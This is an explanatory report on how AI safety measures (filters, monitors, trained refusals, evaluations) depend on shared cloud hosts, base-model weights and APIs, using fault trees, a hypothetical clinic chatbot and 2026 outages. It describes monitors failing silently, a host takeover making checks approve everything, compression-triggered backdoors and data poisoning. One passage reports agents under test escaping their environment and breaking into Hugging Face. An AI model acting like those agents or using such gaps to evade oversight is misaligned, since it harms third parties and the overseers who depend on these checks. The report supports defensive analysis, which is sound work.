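# Single points of failure in the AI supply chain: how safety measures depend on shared compute, weights and APIs

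## What a single point of failure is, and how to find one in a safety measure

A single point of failure is one component or supplier whose failure alone is enough to stop something from working, such as a town's only bridge or an office's only power line. AI safety measures can have single points of failure too. A safety measure is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system, such as a refusal trained into a model, a filter on its inputs, a monitor, a limit on access, or an evaluation before release. Many of these measures depend on parts that an outside company supplies. An outage, an update or a break-in at that company can then switch the measure off, and the AI system may keep answering without it.

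The problem arises because few organisations build an AI system from end to end. The AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components used to build and run such a system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attributes its growth to specialisation. Firms that concentrate on one task become more efficient at it, and their customers come to depend on them. Where a few firms control something everyone needs, a local shock can become a system-wide one. Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. The terms are relative, so a cloud company is upstream of a model developer and downstream of a chip maker. They lose their meaning where the network loops back on itself, as when data from an application's users goes into training the next version of the model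 it runs on.

### From chips to application

The chain begins with chips for training and running models. NVIDIA and AMD design such chips, and TSMC manufactures them on machines from ASML. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud fill data centres with chips and rent out the computing power. Data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor collect and label training examples. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral uses computing power and data to train a base model, a general model that others build on. Training produces the weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it.

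Most businesses need something narrower than a base model. They get it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's own records. The result is called a derivative model, as is a model made by merging several models or compressing one. Some customers download weights to fine-tune them. Others never hold the weights and work through an API, an interface that lets software use a model or service run by someone else. A gateway may sit between the customer and the API and pass requests on to several model providers. The application is at the downstream end of the chain and is the product that a patient or a lawyer sees on the screen.

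Safety measures can be added at several of these layers, and one product often combines measures from more than one layer. The developer of the base model trains refusals into the weights. The company that runs the API may add a content filter. Microsoft, for example, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through an ensemble of classification models on its Azure OpenAI service. A guard model is a model that classifies another model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. The builder of the application may buy a further filter from another company. The base model and the guard models all run on chips in data centres that some company provides.

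Scholars have worried since the 1990s that the "many hands" inside an organisation make it hard to hold anyone responsible for what a computer system does. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), which later writers including Cen and colleagues build on, argues that the people involved now often work for different organisations. Developers have moved to short release cycles and to ready-made functions rented over the network, so a product has become a bundle of services, each controlled by someone else. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which in turn takes readings from thermometers that other people own.

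Cobbe and colleagues make two observations about accountability that also apply to failure. First, a customer may depend on a provider for a function it cannot do without, even though a provider with many customers hardly needs any one of them. Second, the same provider can appear at several points in one chain. In their example, one company hosts an application, supplies the infrastructure under the AI service that the application calls, and sells its own AI service to another company in the chain. The application's developer has a hosting contract with that company and may not know about its other roles.

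*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models the chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a component and an arrow runs from a component to whatever is made from it. A node's parents are the components with arrows leading into it, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on back. With these definitions, one can ask precisely whether two components share an ancestor. Inspecting the components themselves rarely gives the answer. The paper compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because it is hard to tell from a finished model what went into it.

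### Unavailable, altered, compromised

A component can cause a safety measure to fail by becoming unavailable, as when the host of a filter goes down or a provider withdraws a service. The application gets an error message or no reply, so the failure is at least noticeable. The damage depends almost entirely on what the application does next.

A component can also change without notice, still replying promptly but giving different replies. An update to an upstream model may break the components that others have built on it, or make them behave unexpectedly. Hopkins and colleagues add that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect by changing its own part. Cobbe and colleagues observe that customers may learn of the problem only when they see odd behaviour, and may then struggle to find where in the chain it started.

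This can happen even if nothing has malfunctioned. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "failure" for a part that does not work and the broader word "fault" for any wrong state, including that of a part that works properly on a wrong signal. One of its examples is a drawbridge that opens without warning because its attendant gave the command at the wrong time, although the bridge itself responded correctly. Similarly, a filter may correctly pass the first half of a message because a gateway has cut off the second half, and a test of the filter would find nothing wrong with it.

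An attacker compromises a component by gaining control of it or inserting something into it. Attacks described in the literature include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. From the outside, a compromised filter can look the same as one that has merely changed. But an attacker may be able to choose when the fault appears, and has every reason to let the component pass its tests until then. Repeating last year's tests is therefore a poor way to detect a compromise, even though it works fairly well for careless updates.

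### What happens when the check is missing

When a check is unavailable, the application must either fail open, which means letting the waiting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, which means stopping them.

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open among them. By its definition, a product fails open when an error makes it fall back to a less secure state than other available options, such as the weakest encryption algorithm. An application that swaps its filter for a short list of banned words whenever the filter is down therefore fails open, even though it still blocks some text. According to MITRE, designers typically accept the weakness to keep the product working and save on administration and support. At the least, it gives administrators a false sense of security. A security requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015) sets the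 opposite rule for firewalls, routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, which must stop all traffic when they fail.

The firewall rule may not suit every setting. In a clinic, stopping everything means that a patient with an urgent question gets no answer, which is also a safety problem. The rule is also harder to apply to monitors. A filter stands in the path of a message, so an application can easily wait for its result, but a monitor often runs beside the conversation and produces output only when something is wrong. Staff who receive no alerts all afternoon cannot tell whether the patients are fine or the monitor has stopped working. A monitor therefore fails open by default unless it regularly signals that it is running, or the application holds back each answer until the monitor has checked it.

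### The clinic assistant

A clinic, for example, might offer its patients a chatbot that a software firm has fine-tuned from a base model on the clinic's leaflets and past correspondence. An input filter, which the firm bought from a vendor, checks each message before it reaches the chatbot and diverts risky ones to a nurse. A conversation monitor checks the exchanges and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The filter and monitor run on the same host, while the chatbot runs elsewhere. All three derive from the same base model.

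The clinic is invented, but its suppliers are ordinary. Hopkins and colleagues describe an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the app's language model, another fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another provides the hosting, and a developer adds the safety guardrails.

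Suppose a patient asks how far above the prescribed dose of a painkiller it is safe to go. The filter should divert the question. If it does not, the assistant should decline to name a dose, and if the assistant names one all the same, the monitor should alert the staff. The outcome to avoid is that the patient gets a dangerous answer and nobody on the staff hears of it. Three separate things have to go wrong, and this looks like a comfortable margin. (The margin is already thinner for a question that seems harmless and draws a dangerous answer anyway, since an input filter has no reason to stop it.)

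Fault tree analysis is a method for checking whether such a margin is real. The analyst picks one undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. Two kinds of gate connect the faults. An AND gate means that all the faults below it must occur. In an example from the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. An OR gate means that any one of the faults below it is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test, and each of these is the same event, a closed valve, with its cause specified.

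A cut set is a combination of basic faults that can cause the top event, which is the failure being analyzed. It is minimal if every fault in it is needed to cause that failure. A single point of failure is exactly a minimal cut set with one member. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the 1981 manual, draws attention to these single-member sets because one event alone brings about the top event.

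For the clinic, the top event is "dangerous answer, no alert". Directly below it is an AND gate with three inputs: the filter passes the message, the assistant gives a dangerous answer, and the monitor raises no alert. With only these inputs, the tree has one minimal cut set, which has three members. Each input has its own OR gate below it, so the analyst should extend the tree to include those gates.

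- The assistant gives a dangerous answer because of a mistake peculiar to it (a), or because of a defect that it inherited from the base model (B).
- The filter passes the message because of a mistake peculiar to it (f), because the shared host is down and the application fails open (H), or because of the inherited defect (B).
- The monitor raises no alert because of a mistake peculiar to it (m), because the shared host is down (H), or because of the inherited defect (B).

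With "+" for "or" and "·" for "and", the top event is

(a + B) · (f + H + B) · (m + H + B) = B + a·H + a·f·m.

Multiplying out and deleting every combination that contains a shorter one gives the right-hand side, which lists the minimal cut sets. The defect in the base model can cause a failure by itself, and so can a host outage combined with one bad answer, even though the design appeared to need three faults to fail. The designers had only the last term, a·f·m, in mind.

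A defect in the base model (the term B) can make a chatbot, a filter and a monitor built on that model fail together. Suppose the base model handles some turn of phrase badly, and all three derivatives treat a question about an overdose in that phrasing as routine. The filter then passes the question, the chatbot answers it and the monitor doesn't flag it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that the designers counted as separate. NASA's analysts look for it wherever a cut set contains events of the same kind, such as the failure of several identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect can disable all the valves at once. Three models from one base should be checked for the same reason, but a defect may not survive fine-tuning or may show up differently in each model, so the overlap has to be measured in each case.

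The term a·H depends on the rule for outages. If the application fails closed, no answer goes out while the host is down, and the term disappears. Failing closed does not protect against a takeover of the host, because an intruder who controls the machine can make the filter approve everything and the monitor report no problems. Both still reply promptly, so the application has no outage to react to.

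| Smallest combination of faults | If the application fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the shared base model | Dangerous answer, no alert | Dangerous answer, no alert |
| Outage of the shared host, one bad answer | Dangerous answer, no alert | No answers until the host is back |
| Takeover of the shared host, one bad answer | Dangerous answer, no alert | Dangerous answer, no alert |
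| Separate mistakes by assistant, filter and monitor | Dangerous answer, no alert | Dangerous answer, no alert |

Failing closed therefore removes one of the four rows. It helps when a check is unavailable, but not when the check runs and gives the wrong result.

Whether the host is a single point of failure depends on the top event. If the event is "nobody is checking the conversations", the host's failure is enough to cause it, provided the application fails open. The host is not a single point of failure for "dangerous answer, no alert", because the assistant must also give a bad answer. Both events are reasonable concerns, so a clinic that says it has no single point of failure should say which event it means.

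The tree can also be inverted to show how to prevent the top event. NASA's handbook describes the smallest groups of faults whose prevention guarantees that the top event will not occur, and suggests calling them "minimal prevention sets". In the clinic's case, every such set includes the defect in the base model. As long as all three models share a base with that defect, better hosting, a second host and a more careful filter vendor cannot provide that guarantee, even together.

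*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares cut sets with a formal theory of when one event has caused another. Membership in a minimal cut set is sufficient for being a cause, but necessary only in trees that satisfy further assumptions. An accident inquiry that looked only at the minimal cut sets could therefore miss a cause.

### Five parts at 99.9%

Analysts can attach probabilities to a fault tree, and for outages the calculation is short. Suppose that a safety measure needs every one of n components, and that their outages are independent of one another. Its availability, the share of time for which it works, is then the product of theirs:

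A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ.

Engineers say that components are in series when a system needs all of them to work. Suppose the clinic's filter needs a network connection, a gateway, a login service, the shared host and its own software, and each is available 99.9% of the time. The filter is then available only about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵), even though every supplier has delivered the 99.9% it promised. Of the 8,760 hours in a year, the filter is unavailable for about 44, compared with just under 9 for any one component.

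The assumption of independence matters less here than the rule for what happens during an outage, which decides whether the clinic has 44 hours of unfiltered messages or 44 hours without an assistant. The total downtime is 43.8 hours if the five outages never overlap and 8.8 hours if they always coincide. Common causes can only shorten the total downtime of parts in series, but they lengthen it when the parts are backups for each other.

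The figure also covers only one of the three ways to lose a safety measure. A filter counts as available all year even if an update has made it useless or an intruder controls it.

### The list of parts

A fault tree is only as complete as the list of parts it is based on. Both handbooks warn that a tree does not contain all possible causes of failure, only the faults that the analyst judges credible (the 1981 handbook's word) or realistic (the 2002 handbook's). The 1981 handbook has a symbol, a diamond, for a fault that the analyst leaves undeveloped because it matters too little or because information is unavailable. A tree for the clinic assistant would probably have a diamond under the filter, because the clinic knows that it bought a filter but not what the vendor built it from or where the vendor runs it.

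The number of components someone counts also depends on how much of the system they can see. Neumann and Singh define a component as any element that shapes how the system behaves. They point out that a content-moderation service looks like a single component to an outside auditor, while someone with inside access finds a model, further filters, review queues and layers of customisation. Each participant can generally see and control only the parts it manages, and typically nobody can observe all the components and their interactions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the lack of communication between suppliers mostly to commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when two suppliers' technologies are used together, so tests of single parts miss it.

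Engineers developed fault hazard analysis for older projects that also involved many organisations. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, the technique first proved useful on the Minuteman III missile. Its form has a column for the upstream component that could set off each fault, which the clinic would like to fill in. But the technique assumes that one of the organisations is responsible for putting the pieces together. Cobbe and colleagues find that an algorithmic supply chain typically has no one in overall control, and that it may take a different path each time it runs, because the output of one service can decide which service comes next.

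Two kinds of document are meant to supply the missing list. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, with their versions and origins. A dependency register is a maintained record of which functions rely on which suppliers, and whom those suppliers rely on. Omissions from these documents affect which cut sets an analyst can find. For example, the graph of Hopkins and colleagues has nodes for models and datasets but leaves computing power to future work, so it would show the base model that the clinic's three models share but not their host. Cen and colleagues map organisations, so their graph could show that two vendors buy from the same cloud company, but not that a particular filter and a particular monitor run on the same machine.

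Suppose the people responsible for a component know its ancestors only up to m steps back. Hopkins and colleagues call an interaction between more distant ancestors hidden. The clinic's buyers may well have m = 1, meaning they know only the assistant, the filter and the monitor. The tree they can draw then has a single minimal cut set with three members. If they ask where the two checks run, they find the shared host, and the smallest cut set shrinks to two members. To find the cut set with one member, they would have to learn which base model the filter's vendor started from.

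## Compute and cloud hosting

The shared host in the clinic example would in practice be a few rented machines in a cloud company's data centre. Most safety measures need machines like these in addition to those the model uses. Trained refusals are the exception, because they run whenever the model runs, so a power cut that stops the refusals also stops the answers. A guard model uses extra computing power on every message and has to return its result quickly because the user is waiting. A log needs storage and a working connection to it. A monitor needs the log, or a live copy of the conversation, and a machine to process it. Evaluations are large batches of test prompts, which can be delayed a day until hardware is available if the release is delayed too.

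Developers often run safety checks in the same cloud region (a group of neighbouring data centres) as the model, because short distances keep replies fast. One local fault can then disable both. A model that is down gives no harmful answers, so the greater danger is that the model comes back before its checks and runs without them.

### Logs come back last

Two power failures in 2026 had that result. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that on 7 February a transformer failed at a data centre in the West US region. The generators started, but a faulty control system never switched the load to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The service that hosts customers' web applications had errors until about 09:45 UTC. The service that collects monitoring data from such applications had delays and gaps until 04:24 the next morning. Some applications may therefore have been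 answering users for more than 18 hours while their operators saw late or partial records. Azure's alerting service also had gaps.

On 29 May lightning cut the mains supply to West US 2, a region with three availability zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail separately. The generators took over, but parts of the cooling system locked themselves out in more than one zone, and overheating machines shut down in all three. Microsoft had about half of the affected virtual machines running again within two hours. By 20:18 every service had recovered except two that handle logs and monitoring data. Those took until 02:30 the next day because they depended on the storage systems that engineers checked last and then had a backlog to process.

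A late log is nearly as good as a prompt one for an inquiry after an accident. The clinic's monitor, however, fails if its alerts are late, because an alert about an overdose question is of little use six hours later.

The host's own monitoring can also miss a fault. In March an update to the GPT-5.2 model on Azure switched on settings that the software running the model did not support. The service returned an error code that normally means the customer sent a malformed request, and Microsoft had not set its monitoring to treat that code as a possible sign of a fault in its own systems. Microsoft took an hour to detect the problem. By the time it understood the effect on customers, the update had gone out everywhere, and it disrupted seven regions. A filter built on GPT-5.2 with a copy in each of those regions would have had no working backup.

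### When capacity runs short

A check can also fail from overload while every machine is working, and the guard model's vendor might not report an outage. If messages arrive at a rate of λ per second and the guard model can process at most μ, then once λ exceeds μ, a share of 1 − μ/λ cannot be checked in time. For example, if 150 messages arrive each second and the model can check only 100, a third must go through unchecked or go unanswered.

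Vendors usually deal with this by renting more machines as traffic grows, which works only if the cloud company has machines available. Palo Alto Networks (2026), which sells firewalls that run on Azure, told customers on 7 July that it could not add capacity in two regions because Azure was short of computing power there, and it was still waiting for capacity three days later. Although firewalls are not AI filters, a vendor that rents machines for a guard model could run into the same limit.

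There is little direct evidence that paying customers crowd out AI safety work. The best-known case involves research: OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team working on the problem never received it. For live checks, the trade-off would probably be a routine decision, such as shortening a timeout or sending a smaller sample of conversations to the monitor, and such decisions rarely become public.

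Staff may also loosen a check to end an outage. In June 2026 a component failure at OpenAI caused a usage-limit check to fail closed, wrongly rejecting requests as over users' limits. OpenAI introduced a temporary measure to stop these rejections in Codex, its coding tool, until the component recovered. That is reasonable for a usage limit, but if a content filter failed closed on thousands of paying users, its operators would face the same pressure to restore service, and a system designed to fail closed might then fail open partway through the incident.

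### From a cable repair to image moderation

An Azure outage on 23 July 2026 shows how far a network fault can spread. Microsoft's engineers were trying to repair one optical device in the West US region. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) discusses Microsoft's review of the outage.

Before a repair, software listed the equipment the work would affect and wrongly included every optical device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay open, but Microsoft had never designed it for a request covering a whole data centre, so it examined the devices one at a time and approved the job. The system then withdrew the routes, which cut traffic between the region and the outside world. The physical links still looked healthy, so engineers did not connect the problem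 with the repair. An automatic recovery system failed to undo the change because it relied on the connection that was down.

*The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that the outage began at 14:44 UTC, engineers started a rollback at 17:45 and completed it at 18:26, and the last Azure services recovered at 19:41.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its own disruption that day began at 14:44 and that the regional network returned at about 18:26. It blames maintenance at "an infrastructure provider" that spread to too many devices and removed network routes. OpenAI does not name the provider, but the times and the mechanism match so closely that it was almost certainly Microsoft. ChatGPT, the API and Codex all had errors, as did requests for image moderation, which checks whether a picture is acceptable. OpenAI does not say what happened to those images. A customer's application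 that relied on these checks would have let unchecked images through if it failed open, or blocked them if it failed closed.

The provider's automated defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk traffic) then prolonged the outage by activating in more regions and dropping traffic that OpenAI needed. OpenAI did not fully recover until 21:26, three hours after the network had come back.

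Barua points out that traffic that stayed entirely inside West US kept flowing throughout. A monitor in the same region as its model would therefore have kept working on 23 July, and one in another region would have lost contact. This complicates the usual advice to spread a system over several regions, although in February's power failure the distant monitor would have been the better choice. Moving a check away from the model prevents a failure in one building from disabling both, but the check then depends on the network between them.

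The regular signal that shows a monitor is still running needs careful design too. On 29 September, a surge of internal traffic used up the available network connections for Azure's AI services in Sweden. Each copy of a supporting service had to reach a database to pass its health check. The database was working, but the copies could not connect to it, so the system kept restarting them, which left fewer to do the work. Service began to recover after more than five hours, when Microsoft changed the check to remove the need for a remote connection. The next day Azure had the opposite problem when a check marked some network gateways as healthy before they had reloaded their settings, and updates moved on to their backups too early.

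### The outages of 3 September 2026

Six weeks after the West US outage, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Much less public information is available about that day than about the West US outage. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and a copy of OpenAI's status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

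| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | Fix at about 15:17; incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

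SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines, but did not name them. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre is in Memphis and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of its capacity. But SpaceXAI has more than one site in the area and did not say which had failed. Anthropic also rents from other companies, and when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to SpaceXAI.

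No common cause was confirmed for any two of the three companies. The case for one is strongest for Claude and Grok, because of the lease and because their problems began seven minutes apart. Claude's errors started first, but status page times are too imprecise for the order to be strong evidence. Only some of Anthropic's models failed, which is consistent with the loss of one site among several but also with other explanations.

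Little evidence beyond the timing links OpenAI's disruption to the others. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had crowded onto ChatGPT, which could be true alongside the routing error. On 14 July, a routing change at OpenAI had concentrated traffic on a small part of its capacity and overloaded that part, and a service in that state has less room for a rush of new users. Nobody has published traffic figures that would show whether such a rush happened in September.

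Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* cites the companies' own availability figures over 90 days, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, both would be down at once for a fraction 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or roughly 11 minutes a year. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. That is unusual, but chance overlaps should be more common than this calculation implies, because outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes.

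Outsiders could not determine whether there was a shared cause. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare reported no fault in their clouds or networks that morning, which makes some shared causes less likely, but public status pages do not show which building runs each customer's model. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers in this position cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failure is to recur.

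How the morning's outages affected a safety measure depends on where they did not overlap. If an assistant ran on Grok and its input filter ran on one of the affected Claude models, the filter would have had errors for seven minutes before the assistant did, and then both would have had errors until the filter recovered. An assistant on OpenAI's API with the same filter might have kept answering for the whole 2 hours and 53 minutes of the filter's errors, because OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT and Codex but not in the API. If that assistant failed open, it would have answered some requests unfiltered, though not all, because "elevated errors" means that the filter still handled a portion of requests. Using unrelated suppliers for the model and the filter protects against a shared defect, but it also creates more hours in which one runs without the other, so the rule for what to do when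 the filter is down matters more.

### How concentrated the layer is

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of British customers' spending on rented computing infrastructure. If a model's operator and a filter's vendor each chose a cloud company at random, with a 35% chance of choosing Amazon and a 35% chance of choosing Microsoft, they would both choose Amazon or both choose Microsoft about a quarter of the time (0.35² + 0.35²). These market shares cover all kinds of cloud computing, not just AI, and two systems hosted by the same company may run in different regions or buildings. Better measures are described in "Mapping dependencies from public evidence".

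Chip-making is even more concentrated. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips in 2019, according to a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. Its share is probably somewhat lower now that TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona.

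These two kinds of concentration threaten safety measures at different speeds. A cloud outage can stop a filter within seconds. If a chip factory closed, the chips already in data centres would keep running, but over the following months operators would find that they could not expand. Shortages like the one that stopped Palo Alto Networks from adding firewalls would become more common, and operators would have to choose more often between serving customers and checking the model's output.

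### Chokepoints as points of control

A serious argument for this concentration is that it makes AI easier to regulate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas large clusters of chips can be detected, their use can be measured, their owners can deny access, and few firms supply the chips. A government can therefore learn who is training large models, steer access to hardware and enforce rules by dealing with a handful of companies. Spreading chips and clouds over thousands of suppliers would reduce the damage from a single outage but make this oversight much harder.

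Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, develop the argument for cloud companies, which they want to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The companies would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Much of this needs no access to a customer's data. A provider already knows how many chips it rents out and for how long, and from that it can estimate the computing power used:

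C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r the operations each can perform per second, u the share of that speed achieved in practice, and t the time in seconds. For 10,000 chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% for 90 days, C is about 3 × 10²⁵. A US executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this customer would fall below the line. Heim, Fist and colleagues add that patterns of use can help a provider tell training from the everyday running of a model.

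The estimate gets worse if a customer divides its work among several providers, as Anthropic does, because each sees only its own part. The provider also learns almost nothing from the estimate about whether a safety measure works, because a filter that approves every message uses about as much computing power as one that judges them well. The argument for chokepoints is therefore strong for rules about who may train very large models, but weak for checks like the clinic's.

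Providers can apply such rules only if they know who their customers are, and the US government has been slow to require them to find out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting duty. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order that stayed in force, but by the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule. In May 2025 it did warn cloud companies that they may need an export licence if they know a customer from China will use their chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

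An enforcement point can also fail, and the incidents of 2026 suggest three ways. It may miss what it should catch. For most of a day in February, records of the kind that Heim, Fist and colleagues want providers to keep would have been late or incomplete in West US. It may fail to block something, as happened at OpenAI on 25 July, when engineers withdrew a faulty configuration but a bug kept the block on it from taking effect and an automated process reinstalled it. Or it may block too much, as the denial-of-service protection did on 23 July. If the cloud company's ability to cut off a customer is the only thing preventing a forbidden use, the failure of that ability is, in fault-tree terms, a cut set with one member. A separate control at the developer would add a second member if it does not run on the same cloud.

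Suspending a customer's account can remove a safety measure. If a provider suspends an account that holds both a chatbot and its filter, both stop. If it suspends the filter vendor's account, every chatbot that relies on the vendor and fails open keeps running without the filter.

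## Model weights and the places that distribute them

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter prompts and replies, look for patterns of misuse and ban customers. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, without any of these measures.

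The danger with an open-weight model is that thousands of people may build on the same file, and a defect in it can reach all of them. Theft is not a concern because the developer publishes the weights.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in its weights, so every copy has it, although whoever holds a copy can remove that tendency by training the model further. Filters, account bans and monitoring are separate programs and records on the developer's servers, so they aren't copied with the weights.

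An accident in July 2026 gave some idea of how much these separate programs matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without the classifiers that guard its public products. Working as agents, using software tools with little supervision, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its production safeguards would have detected this activity as unsafe. The company was judging its own product after the event, but if it is right, a thief who took the weights would get the models without those safeguards, roughly as they were when they attacked Hugging Face.

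A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. The files are also easy to pass on. At two bytes per parameter (the individual numbers in the weights), a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The largest models are many times bigger, so stealing one takes longer and is easier to notice.

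Model weights have already leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models, so keeping that model secret had depended on the customer's staff as well as Mistral's own.

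Recalling a model is hard even for a company that controls all the machines, and harder after a public leak, when nobody has a list of machines to search. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. By 23 July it had locked away the prototype's weights and reported that all work with the prototype's model family had been shut down. Two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the prototype. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that it had missed.

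Theft of the weights is enough by itself to let someone use a model with no filter or monitor, however many filters the API has. In a fault tree with that top event, the theft is a cut set with one member. Deliberate release of the weights has the same effect. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one remains in use wherever people do not replace it.

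### What a derivative inherits

After fine-tuning the clinic's chatbot, the software firm might compress it to run on cheaper hardware. This is usually done by quantisation, which means storing each of the model's weights less precisely. Finally, the firm builds an application around the compressed copy, with its own instructions and filters.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so much of what the base model learned survives, including its mistakes. Compression rounds the weights. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that models stored at 4 bits per weight scored about as well on tests of trustworthiness as the originals. Scores fell markedly at 3 bits, as they did when the researchers deleted half of the weights. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision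 and badly once a user compresses it. A clean test of the original is therefore weak evidence that a compressed copy from an untrusted source is safe.

| Property of the base model | Where it resides | What happens to it in a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, defects, backdoors | Weights | Often persist, sometimes in weaker form |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Usually survive mild compression; further training can remove them |
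| API filters, bans and monitoring | Developer's servers | Lost |
| Limits on permitted use | Licence | Sometimes missing from the new licence |
| Warnings and known faults | Documentation | Often shortened or dropped |
| Safety test results | Report on one version | No longer reliable without a new test |

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such inheritance across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face by linking each derivative to the parent its maker declared. IBM's Granite 3.1, one of the paper's smaller examples, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and 13 compressed, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

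Some licence restrictions and documentation are lost as models are adapted. About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the terms. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often took one without such conditions. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model and its risks, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text.

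These figures probably understate common ancestry, because Laufer and colleagues could count only declared parents. They also treated different sizes of a model from the same developer as unrelated, although such models may well share training data. But the depth of the family trees exaggerates the problem, since many models have hardly any users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measures downloads instead. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued general training for 16% and compressed models for 4%. Only 7% of downloads went to models derived two or more times, so a buyer tracing a model's origins will usually need to go back only one step.

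Some of the shared files are themselves safety measures. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of explicit images, which they suggest people may use for content moderation. A defect in that file could weaken image filters in unrelated products.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons a base model's training data can put a defect into the model before anyone downloads it. The defect can be a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

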